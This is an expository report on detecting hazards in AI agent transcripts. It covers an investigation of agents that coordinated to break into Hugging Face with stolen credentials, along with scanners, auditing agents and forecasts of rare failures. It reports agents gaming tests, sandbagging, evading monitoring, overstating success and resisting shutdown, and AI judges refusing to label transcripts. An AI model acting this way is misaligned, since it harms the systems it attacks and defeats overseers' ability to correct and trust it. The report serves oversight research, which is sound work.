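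The investigators also took some time to notice several of the analysts' errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Even the search for falsified records missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. METR expects other errors remain.

The investigators also had one agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some conflicts between agents. This was the closest the investigation came to having a model do exploratory review, and it suggests that such a search can provide useful leads if people have time to check them.

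More worryingly, the analysts seemed too charitable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which the investigators had review the case, wrote that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it.

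This slant could affect even a careful human reader, who can check the transcript to correct a lenient description but would still miss passages the analyst didn't select.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this risk, although different models can share blind spots.

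Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI output. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that a similar inquiry in six days would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The reading times support the claim about feasibility. The analysts let the investigators cover far more of the collection than they could have read, but the investigators had to rely on judgements that they could only partly check. Researchers have measured recall for some scanners, but nobody measured it for the analysts, so the number of important events they missed is unknown.

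### How OpenAI noticed the attack

The investigators knew from the start that agents had attacked Hugging Face, just as the teams that searched for a hidden objective knew there was something to find. Their work therefore tests how well people can reconstruct a known incident, and is much weaker evidence of how likely people are to discover one. The investigators could also ask for more data when their explanation seemed incomplete.

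The attack was also common in their material, since about 700 of the 1,300 transcripts came from agents that took part. It was fairly common even in the full set of tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 30,000, about 2.3% joined the attack. A random sample of 200 transcripts would then have had a 99% chance of including at least one from a participating agent. But if those transcripts averaged a million tokens, reading them in full would have taken 10,000 hours, so length was a greater obstacle than rarity in this incident.

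OpenAI's own account provides some evidence about first discovery. Its technical report on the incident describes several occasions on which OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
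| June 27 | A security alert about unusual network activity | Traced it to the hacking tests and let them continue |
| July 5 | An alert after agents overloaded an internal service | Found a break-in, repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
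| July 19 | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigated, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The three alerts came from systems that monitored OpenAI's computers and network, not from people reading transcripts. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed the activity in May. By the time staff connected the July 19 alert to Hugging Face, the attack there had been over for a week.

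Responders to the June alert noticed a hazard but did not recognise its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they traced the alert to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, but they already had evidence that agents were coordinating without permission. More careful reading would have helped only if it had changed their minds about what this evidence meant.

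OpenAI also had programs that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It also used what it had learned to improve its monitoring for a review of millions of earlier runs, which found that related behaviour, including unauthorised communication between agents, had appeared during training.

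Even a timely alert would have helped only if someone had decided to act on it. OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts from these monitors. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

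## Automated reading of existing transcripts compared with human reading

Nobody measured how much the AI analysts missed in the Hugging Face investigation, but other researchers have tested automated readers on transcripts with known labels. A program can read every transcript in a collection, so a hazard is no longer missed just because nobody opened the right file. But the program still has to detect the hazard, and a person then has to distinguish it from the program's false alarms.

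### How programs read transcripts

The simplest scanners search for fixed words or actions, and they work very well on behaviour that always takes the same form. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this on agents that matched orders to delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders marked complete, so an agent could cheat by deleting difficult orders from its list or marking unfinished ones complete. A program with one rule for each trick caught all 14 runs in which an agent tried to cheat, and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model, caught 9 of the 14 with the same number of false alarms.

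A language-model judge checks one transcript at a time against a written description of the behaviour. Unlike a keyword search, it doesn't depend on exact wording, but it is less reliable on long transcripts. Kezendirane cites a finding by Martin and Roger that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the judge one message at a time, but then it can't detect when an action breaks an instruction from an earlier message.

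An agent can also search a whole collection of transcripts. It decides which ones to open, compares them and follows up leads, much as a human explorer does. This lets it connect events in different transcripts, but it may never open the one that contains the hazard.

### What a scanner adds to a human reader

In the running example, 5 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hazard. Suppose a judge has 95% recall for this kind of hazard and a 2% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 205 transcripts, of which 4 or 5 contain a hazard and about 200 are harmless. Only 2.3% of the flagged transcripts contain a hazard, but that is 46 times the rate in the whole collection.

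A person who reads all 205 transcripts and recognises 70% of the hazards in them has a 66.5% chance of reporting any given hazard (0.95 × 0.7) and about a 99.6% chance of reporting at least one of the five (1 − 0.335⁵). Reading 200 random transcripts takes about as long but gives a 7% chance of reporting at least one.

The result also holds for a weaker reader. Because of the prevalence effect, people may miss more than 30% of hazards when only 2.3% of the flags are real, but a reader with 43% recall would still have a 93% chance of reporting at least one hazard. This calculation assumes that the judge's misses are independent. If the five hazards are so similar that the judge flags either all of them or none, a reader with 70% recall has about a 95% chance of success.

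If the hazards are of a kind that nobody described to the judge, and its recall is zero, it still flags about 200 harmless transcripts. The person reads them all with no chance of finding a hazard, which is worse than reading at random.

Kezendirane's experiment shows that a judge's recall can be zero in this situation. The experiment included a third trick, which no rule or prompt mentioned. The agent added irrelevant orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 runs with this trick and none of 25 more. It usually described the agent's action correctly but classified the run as an incomplete task. One version of the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress, but this made no difference. Larger models might do better, but a broad definition evidently doesn't guarantee that a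 judge will apply it to a new case. A human reader who saw only the verdicts would never learn about the trick.

### What people noticed before programs counted it

Evaluators usually learn what to scan for by reading transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) gives the full account of the 6,390 hacking transcripts mentioned at the start of this report. The analysts first read failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused outright, while others gave up after an initial attempt and began asking the user for help or writing long farewells.

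The analysts then counted messages, which required no language model. About 30% of the runs by one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those runs were apologies for not complying. B4 usually sent these apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search found a standard apology in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of another model's. AISI's shorter summary mentions only the 10% figure for refusals, which understates the problem.

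A language model checked individual messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task could not be solved. Three models made such statements in 20–60% of their messages on ten unsolved tasks. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking 10,000 similar transcripts would cost about £3,300, far less than having people read them.

All of these checks followed up something the readers had noticed or suspected, and the readers had looked only at failures. The analysts acknowledge that they had no fixed procedure for choosing or recording what they read and only spot-checked the language model's answers.

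*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched for cheating by AI agents. Here too, people had found many of the tricks before the automated search. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the company Scale AI had caught models looking up test answers online. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had discovered agents reading later versions of the code in the project's history. CAISI wrote scanners for such known tricks, ran them over its old transcripts and had people check each successful case. The table gives the share of runs that agents solved by cheating. CAISI presents these figures as lower bounds.

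| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench (hacking exercises) | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked on CyBench had tried to guess an answer at least once, but that none had succeeded. To a reviewer looking for hazards, a failed attempt can matter as much as a successful one, so scanning only high-scoring runs would be a mistake.

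*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Holistic Agent Leaderboard audit, which relied on an interactive tool, Docent, from the beginning. The auditors had 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests, and used Docent to find that benchmark examples had leaked into one agent's instructions. They also had a model answer yes-or-no questions about six kinds of problem, and learned that in many failed runs the agent had broken an instruction. These questions only measured problems that someone had already named, whereas Docent helped the auditors discover the leak.

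A July 2026 study by Mohl and colleagues looked for four kinds of flaw in tests for agents: answers left within the agent's reach, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer format. Five people first labelled 770 transcripts without scanners. They found so few clear cases that the researchers had to create artificial ones to develop the scanners.

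The finished scanners found flaws that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported. For example, one task in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, was to run three programs and report the labels in the resulting chart. The agent read the labels in the code without running the programs. Mohl and colleagues say people would have been unlikely to find some of the flaws by reading random transcripts. But these were new examples of the four kinds of flaw that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the study doesn't provide evidence that scanners discover new kinds.

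### False alarms and how to sort them

Real scanners are often much less accurate than the one in the example. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for each flaw and compared the results with human labels. In the table, a flag from either model counts as a detection.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 recall | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Recall of either | False-alarm rate of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
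| Answers within reach | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| Guessable tasks | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Many of these estimates are rough because there were few real cases. For instance, the recall of 78% for broken tools could be anything from 45% to 100%.

Some false alarms arose because the scanners did not account for the test's purpose. They flagged missing software in CORE-Bench, although installing it was part of the task. They also flagged nearly every run of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to look for information that someone has tried to protect. A scanner for real break-ins would have the same problem with hacking exercises, because a harmless run can contain the same commands as a dangerous one.

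Scanners do better on obvious cheating. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models on transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Every model caught one agent that had rewritten the scoring function to give itself full marks and had explained this in its reasoning. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, so the detection rate for spontaneous sandbagging may differ.

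Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Evaluators should therefore count the transcripts that a scanner failed to judge, or they could mistake a refusal for a clean result.

The next table applies these rates to the running example. It assumes that the reviewer has 70% recall and has time to read only 200 transcripts, picked at random from those the scanner flagged.

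| Scanner's recall and false-alarm rate | Transcripts flagged | Flags that are real | Chance of reporting a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 2% | 205 | 2.3% | Over 99% |
| 80% and 5% | 504 | 0.8% | 72% |
| 75% and 20% | 2,003 | 0.2% | 24% |
| No scanner | | | 7% |

When reading time is limited, a high false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than somewhat lower recall. The scanner in the third row catches nearly as many hazards as the one in the second, but it flags four times as many harmless transcripts. Reading everything it flags would take more than 330 hours at ten minutes per transcript.

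CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" scanners that flag, for example, every internet search or every solution that differs from the expected one. These scanners raise many false alarms, but people who read the flags may notice tricks they would not have thought to describe. They then use what they learn to write narrower instructions, with examples of what to include and exclude, which reduces the false alarms. The narrower scanners may miss unfamiliar tricks, so it makes sense to run an overzealous one again whenever a new model arrives.

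Information from outside the transcript also reduced false alarms. CAISI's scanners often mistook a normal solution to a hacking exercise for cheating until they received the intended solution and the official score. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the final system, which has three models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and reports cases that average at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's random errors but, like a majority vote, it can discard a hazard that only one of the three recognises. For severe hazards, evaluators could instead have a person read anything that any one model rates highly.

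They can also rank the flags and read the most suspicious first, which would improve on the random picks in the table. They should still read a few transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because a hazard that the scanner never flags could be found only in those. AISI still has people review transcripts for cheating before it publishes any results on what a model can do.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The second conclusion holds only for fairly common behaviour. If a scanner with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* flags a share *s* of transcripts, the prevalence is (*s* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). Suppose *r* is 80% and *f* is 5%, but the evaluator believes *f* is 4.9%. A true prevalence of 10% is then estimated as 10.1%, but a true prevalence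 of 0.05% is estimated as 0.18%, almost four times the true value.

Some behaviours of concern fall between these extremes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. For each behaviour, a scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about as many false alarms as there were severe cases, so estimates this small depend heavily on how carefully someone checks the flags.

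### Searching a whole collection with Meerkat

A judge that reads one transcript at a time can't find a hazard that exists only across several. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes Meerkat, a system built to find such hazards. In the paper's example, someone asks a model for the parts of ransomware in separate conversations: a program that encrypts files and saves the key, instructions on recovering encrypted files, and a web page that demands payment in bitcoin. Each request could have an innocent explanation on its own.

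Meerkat converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so similar transcripts have similar numbers. It then groups the transcripts into clusters, which it divides into smaller ones. An AI agent receives the clusters and a description of the behaviour to look for. It can skip large groups of ordinary requests, open a suspicious group, compare its members and look for related transcripts elsewhere. It then scores each transcript by how likely it is to be part of a violation. Clustering helps because the pieces of one attack often concern the same subject. In the example, the requests about encryption end up side by side instead of hundreds of transcripts apart.

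The researchers tested Meerkat on collections in which six transcripts formed an attack and the rest were harmless. They measured average precision. For each attack transcript in the ranked list, this measure takes the share of transcripts up to and including that one that belong to the attack, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores about 0.05 with 120 transcripts and 0.01 with 600. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3.5. The plain agent searched the same collection without clusters.

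| Attack | Transcripts | Meerkat | Plain agent | Judge reading one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 120 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Cyber | 600 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Biological | 120 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Biological | 600 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The judge did no better than chance in three of the four rows, as expected when no single transcript reveals the attack. Searching the collection as a whole clearly helped, but the evidence that clustering helped is much weaker. With GPT-5.4 mini, the plain agent scored much higher than Meerkat on the small cyber collection (0.84 against 0.45) but lower on the large one (0.14 against 0.30). When two other methods that combine evidence from several transcripts are included, Meerkat came first in only four of the eight comparisons, although Stein and colleagues describe it as better in every setting.

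Meerkat's scores fell sharply as the collections grew, and a collection of 10,000 transcripts would be about 17 times the size of the largest one tested. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports that the advantage of its method, which monitors groups of users instead of single transcripts, narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large.

More computation helped with the hardest cases. On a cyber attack hidden among 600 transcripts, Meerkat succeeded in 10% of attempts when GPT-5.4 reasoned briefly and in 50% when it used 13 times as many tokens. An attempt counted as a success if the attack's transcripts merely tended to rank higher than harmless ones. An evaluator who ran the search several times would not know which attempts had succeeded, and would have to check the highest-ranked transcripts from each.

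Searching the whole collection helps much less when a single transcript is enough to reveal the behaviour. Meerkat sometimes did better than the judge and sometimes worse on tests of cheating in coding tasks. On a test of covert sabotage, its average precision was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the judge. Evaluators can therefore use a judge for hazards that appear in one run, and use the more complex search only when agents may be coordinating or misuse may be spread over many conversations.

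### What later audits found

When a second audit of the same records finds more cases than the first, the first missed at least the difference. Stein and colleagues searched CyBench transcripts using Meerkat with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed the results by hand. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, by four models on 13 tasks. CAISI had reported four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. If both had searched the same runs for the same behaviour, CAISI's recall would have been at most 25%.

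However, the two audits may not have covered the same runs, and CAISI's four cases all involved looking up answers online, while Meerkat looked for any shortcut. Their percentages (0.3% and 3.4%) are even harder to compare, because CAISI's is a share of all runs and Meerkat's is a share of successful ones. The fourfold increase is therefore good evidence that cheating was more common than published counts suggested, but weak evidence about how much CAISI's reviewers missed.

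Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks and includes transcripts on its public leaderboard, is a clearer case. Meerkat searched 364 successful runs from the top-ranked submission. The submission's software added a file to the agent's instructions, and on at least two tasks that file contained the correct answer. One file contained a note that an earlier run had failed, along with what that run should have written. Stein and colleagues confirmed nine such runs. They estimate that the submission would have dropped from first place to 14th if every run that mentioned these files were excluded, although many of the files seem to have contained only ordinary guidance.

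Each of these nine transcripts showed the agent reading the answer, so a person could have noticed it without a tool. Someone who opened 30 of the 364 transcripts at random would have had a slightly better than even chance of opening at least one of the nine. People either had not read that many or had not recognised what they saw. Meerkat also searched about 900 successful runs from six other submissions and found only one attempt to cheat, which failed.

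Something similar happened with SWE-bench. Users discovered that agents could read later versions of the code, and people then went back to the transcripts behind the leaderboard to see how much this had affected the results. Those transcripts were already public, but people didn't search them for this evidence until they had a specific question. Old transcripts are worth keeping because a scanner written for a newly discovered hazard can search all of them, whereas human readers would have to start again.

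### Human labels as a yardstick

Most figures for a scanner's recall come from comparing it with people, so people's mistakes affect them. Suppose 100 transcripts contain a hazard and human labellers find 70 of them. If a scanner finds the same 70 and 10 others, its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 80%, and the 10 extra hazards count as false alarms. If the scanner still found 80 hazards but its hits were unrelated to the labellers' hits, it would find about 56 of their 70. Its measured recall of 80% would then be right, but about 24 real hazards would count as false alarms.

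Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders may have missed flaws, especially in long transcripts full of code, and that what counts as a flaw is partly a matter of opinion. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent used a secret key, apparently from its training data, and neither the human grader nor the scanners gave a definite answer on whether this was cheating. The graders of the final test could also see the scanners' output, which may have drawn their attention to the same passages and increased agreement.

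Agreement between two models can't replace human labels, because both models can make the same error. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tempts agents with shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a set of mostly difficult runs. The two models agreed on 23 of the runs with clear labels, but people disagreed with both models on five of those 23. The models would probably do better on ordinary runs.

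The rarer a hazard is, the more transcripts have to be screened to measure recall. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within about 8.5 percentage points takes roughly 100 confirmed cases, which would mean screening 1,000 transcripts at 10% prevalence. At the 0.05% prevalence in the running example, it would mean screening 200,000. This is why seeded cases are useful for testing scanners as well as people.

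Evaluators can sometimes do without human judgement. Kezendirane replayed every action in a simulator, undid the suspected manipulation and checked whether the score fell. This showed whether the cheating had worked, even when two runs had the same score. The method required a small, fully controlled environment, unlike the open internet.

Outside records can also settle cases that a transcript leaves open. For *BenchShield* (2026), researchers gave a model only the task description, transcript and official result of 40 runs, and asked whether each involved reward hacking. By majority vote over three attempts, the model missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those without it, which is worse than guessing. Kezendirane reports 96% accuracy for the researchers' own system, which uses records from the computers that run the test. A human reader with only the transcript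 would lack the same evidence, however carefully they read.

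## Automated search for the situations that trigger failures

Someone who reads every transcript perfectly will still miss a hazard if no run put the agent in a situation that triggers it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) makes this point about evaluating agents from logs, which may not cover dangerous cases that have not happened yet. Anthropic's alignment tests had this gap before the break-ins because they included no exercise of that kind.

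Elicitation means creating situations in which an agent may show a behaviour. Testers choose the task, the tools and the messages, run the agent and check what it does. Red teaming is elicitation that deliberately tries to make the agent misbehave. There are far too many possible situations to try them all, and trying them at random fails for the same reason as reading at random, so researchers have built programs that learn which situations to try.

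### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how much effort a directed search can save. Their agents drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body upright. A failure meant hitting a wall or falling over, and the simulator detected failures automatically.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting situation, such as a particular track or posture. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from records of the same agents earlier in training, when they failed much more often. The search program drew a batch of ordinary starting situations, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

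The table gives the average number of attempts needed to find one failure. The main figure is the median of five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Standing | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Random testing would need about 330,000 attempts, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing the typical standing agent fall. The agent's entire training took fewer than 300,000 attempts. An evaluator who ran an ordinary number of tests would probably have seen no failures and concluded that the agent was safe.

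Uesato and colleagues also retested each agent from the starts where it had failed during training. This usually found a fall sooner than random testing, but one of the five standing agents had learned to handle all of those starts and could still fall from others. Evaluators who test a new model only on its predecessors' known failures likewise risk missing other failures.

A search that favours risky situations makes failures look more common than they are, but the researchers could correct for this. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted risk of a start *x*. The program accepted each ordinary start with probability *f*(*x*)^*α*, where *α* controls how strongly it favoured risky ones. Each failure counted as 1/*f*(*x*)^*α* and every other attempt as 0, so a failure from a start that was ten times as likely to be accepted counted a tenth as much. Multiplying the average count per attempt by the average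 of *f*(*x*)^*α* over ordinary starts gives an estimate of the failure rate. For the standing task, this method needed 15,000 attempts to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random sampling needed 510,000.

This correction works only if the program can draw situations in the same proportions as the agent will meet them. A simulator can supply these, but nobody has an equivalent source for everything users might ask of a general-purpose agent. The method also assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. That is doubtful for hazards that require skill, because testing an agent that can't publish a software package won't reveal that a more capable successor might publish a malicious one.

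Later programs apply the same idea to language models, searching over messages, documents and simulated workplaces instead of tracks and postures. *CART* (2026) describes a program that starts with broad coverage and uses each result to choose the next test. It found more failures than a fixed set of tests for every model where a comparison was available, although the paper cautions that these results don't estimate failure rates in real use. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that searches for categories of user requests that lead a model to misbehave. A category is often more informative than one strange request, since real users are more likely to send something that falls within it.

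### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure they have never seen. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular text.

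Small probabilities add up when a model has many users. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues base the forecast on the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share *S* of prompts that score above *ψ* roughly follows a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, and they fit *a* and *b* to the ten prompts' scores. The highest score among *n* prompts should be about the score that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceed. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives that score as *ψₙ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−*ψₙ*)).

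Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each of the next two tenfold increases, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Yet testers who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful.

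Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Only 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

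They also tested whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of how many system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead to such a choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

Applying this to agents would be much harder. Sampling 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 full runs, and something has to check each one for the hazard. If a language-model judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, even a task that never triggers the hazard will appear to have an elicitation probability of 2%, and the forecast will mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. The method also requires defining the behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' requests differ from the test prompts.

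As they point out, searching directly for the worst prompt can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss important ones by varying the wrong part of the situation.

### Auditors that run their own tests

Some AI agents now carry out the whole investigation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes three of them. One used chat, searches of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity to attempt the hidden-objective exercise that three of four human teams had solved. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, much as people do, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would be enough to give about a 43% chance of at least one success. The copies therefore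 probably missed the same things, or the combining agent did not always recognise the right answer.

Another of the agents held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any concerning behaviour. It found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*Petri*, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works in a similar way. A researcher describes in a few sentences what to investigate. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. A judge model scores each conversation, and people read the most worrying ones. The first trial used 111 such descriptions on 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since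 Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

A blind test shows how much it helps to have a person read the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. A researcher who also read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

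The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts. But many other transcripts contained milder misbehaviour, so the averages hid the clear cases. The person succeeded by reading a few extreme cases instead of relying on a summary. This was one expert, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits and knew some of the models might be saboteurs. The saboteurs also made no special effort to avoid detection.

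*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

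| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Success rates differed greatly by training method. On the hardest group of models, the tools averaged a 22.2% success rate, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

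The Petri summaries made the agent slightly worse overall because it relied on them too much. Agents given the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents given summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. They noticed more often that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). An early hypothesis can apparently narrow an automated search, as it can a human one.

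These success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 20% before the audit, and an auditor with 35.5% recall and no false positives finds nothing. By the earlier formula, the chance falls only to about 14%. Real auditors may do better, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are more capable. They may also do worse, because every AuditBench model had something to find, and behaviours that researchers deliberately train in may be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident.

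### When the test looks like a test

Even when an auditor creates the right situation, a model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a model could tell audits from real use. They showed a judge model one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was the test. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong half the time. On audits for cheating in coding tasks, the judge was wrong only 4.6% of the time.

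They then gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from, and the rate rose to 32.8%. But in a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this, the rate stayed near zero even with these resources. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15%, and combining the rewrite with the resources raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Extreme situations are rare in real use, so encountering one is some evidence of a test, however convincing the details are. The most severe hazards may therefore be the hardest to test realistically.

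The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. It may cheat whether or not it suspects a test, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests less recognisable, and an add-on to Petri's third version runs tests with the model's real system prompt and software.

The auditor's instructions also affect the results. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues ran Petri with four combinations of auditor and target, scoring behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor an open-source codebase for inspiration lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two, the score was already close to the minimum.

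Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related test raised cheating scores in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the abstract of the paper describing that test produced most of the same increase, so the auditor seems to have learned mainly what kind of situation provokes cheating, and much less about the particular target. The increase did not recur in a different cheating scenario, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

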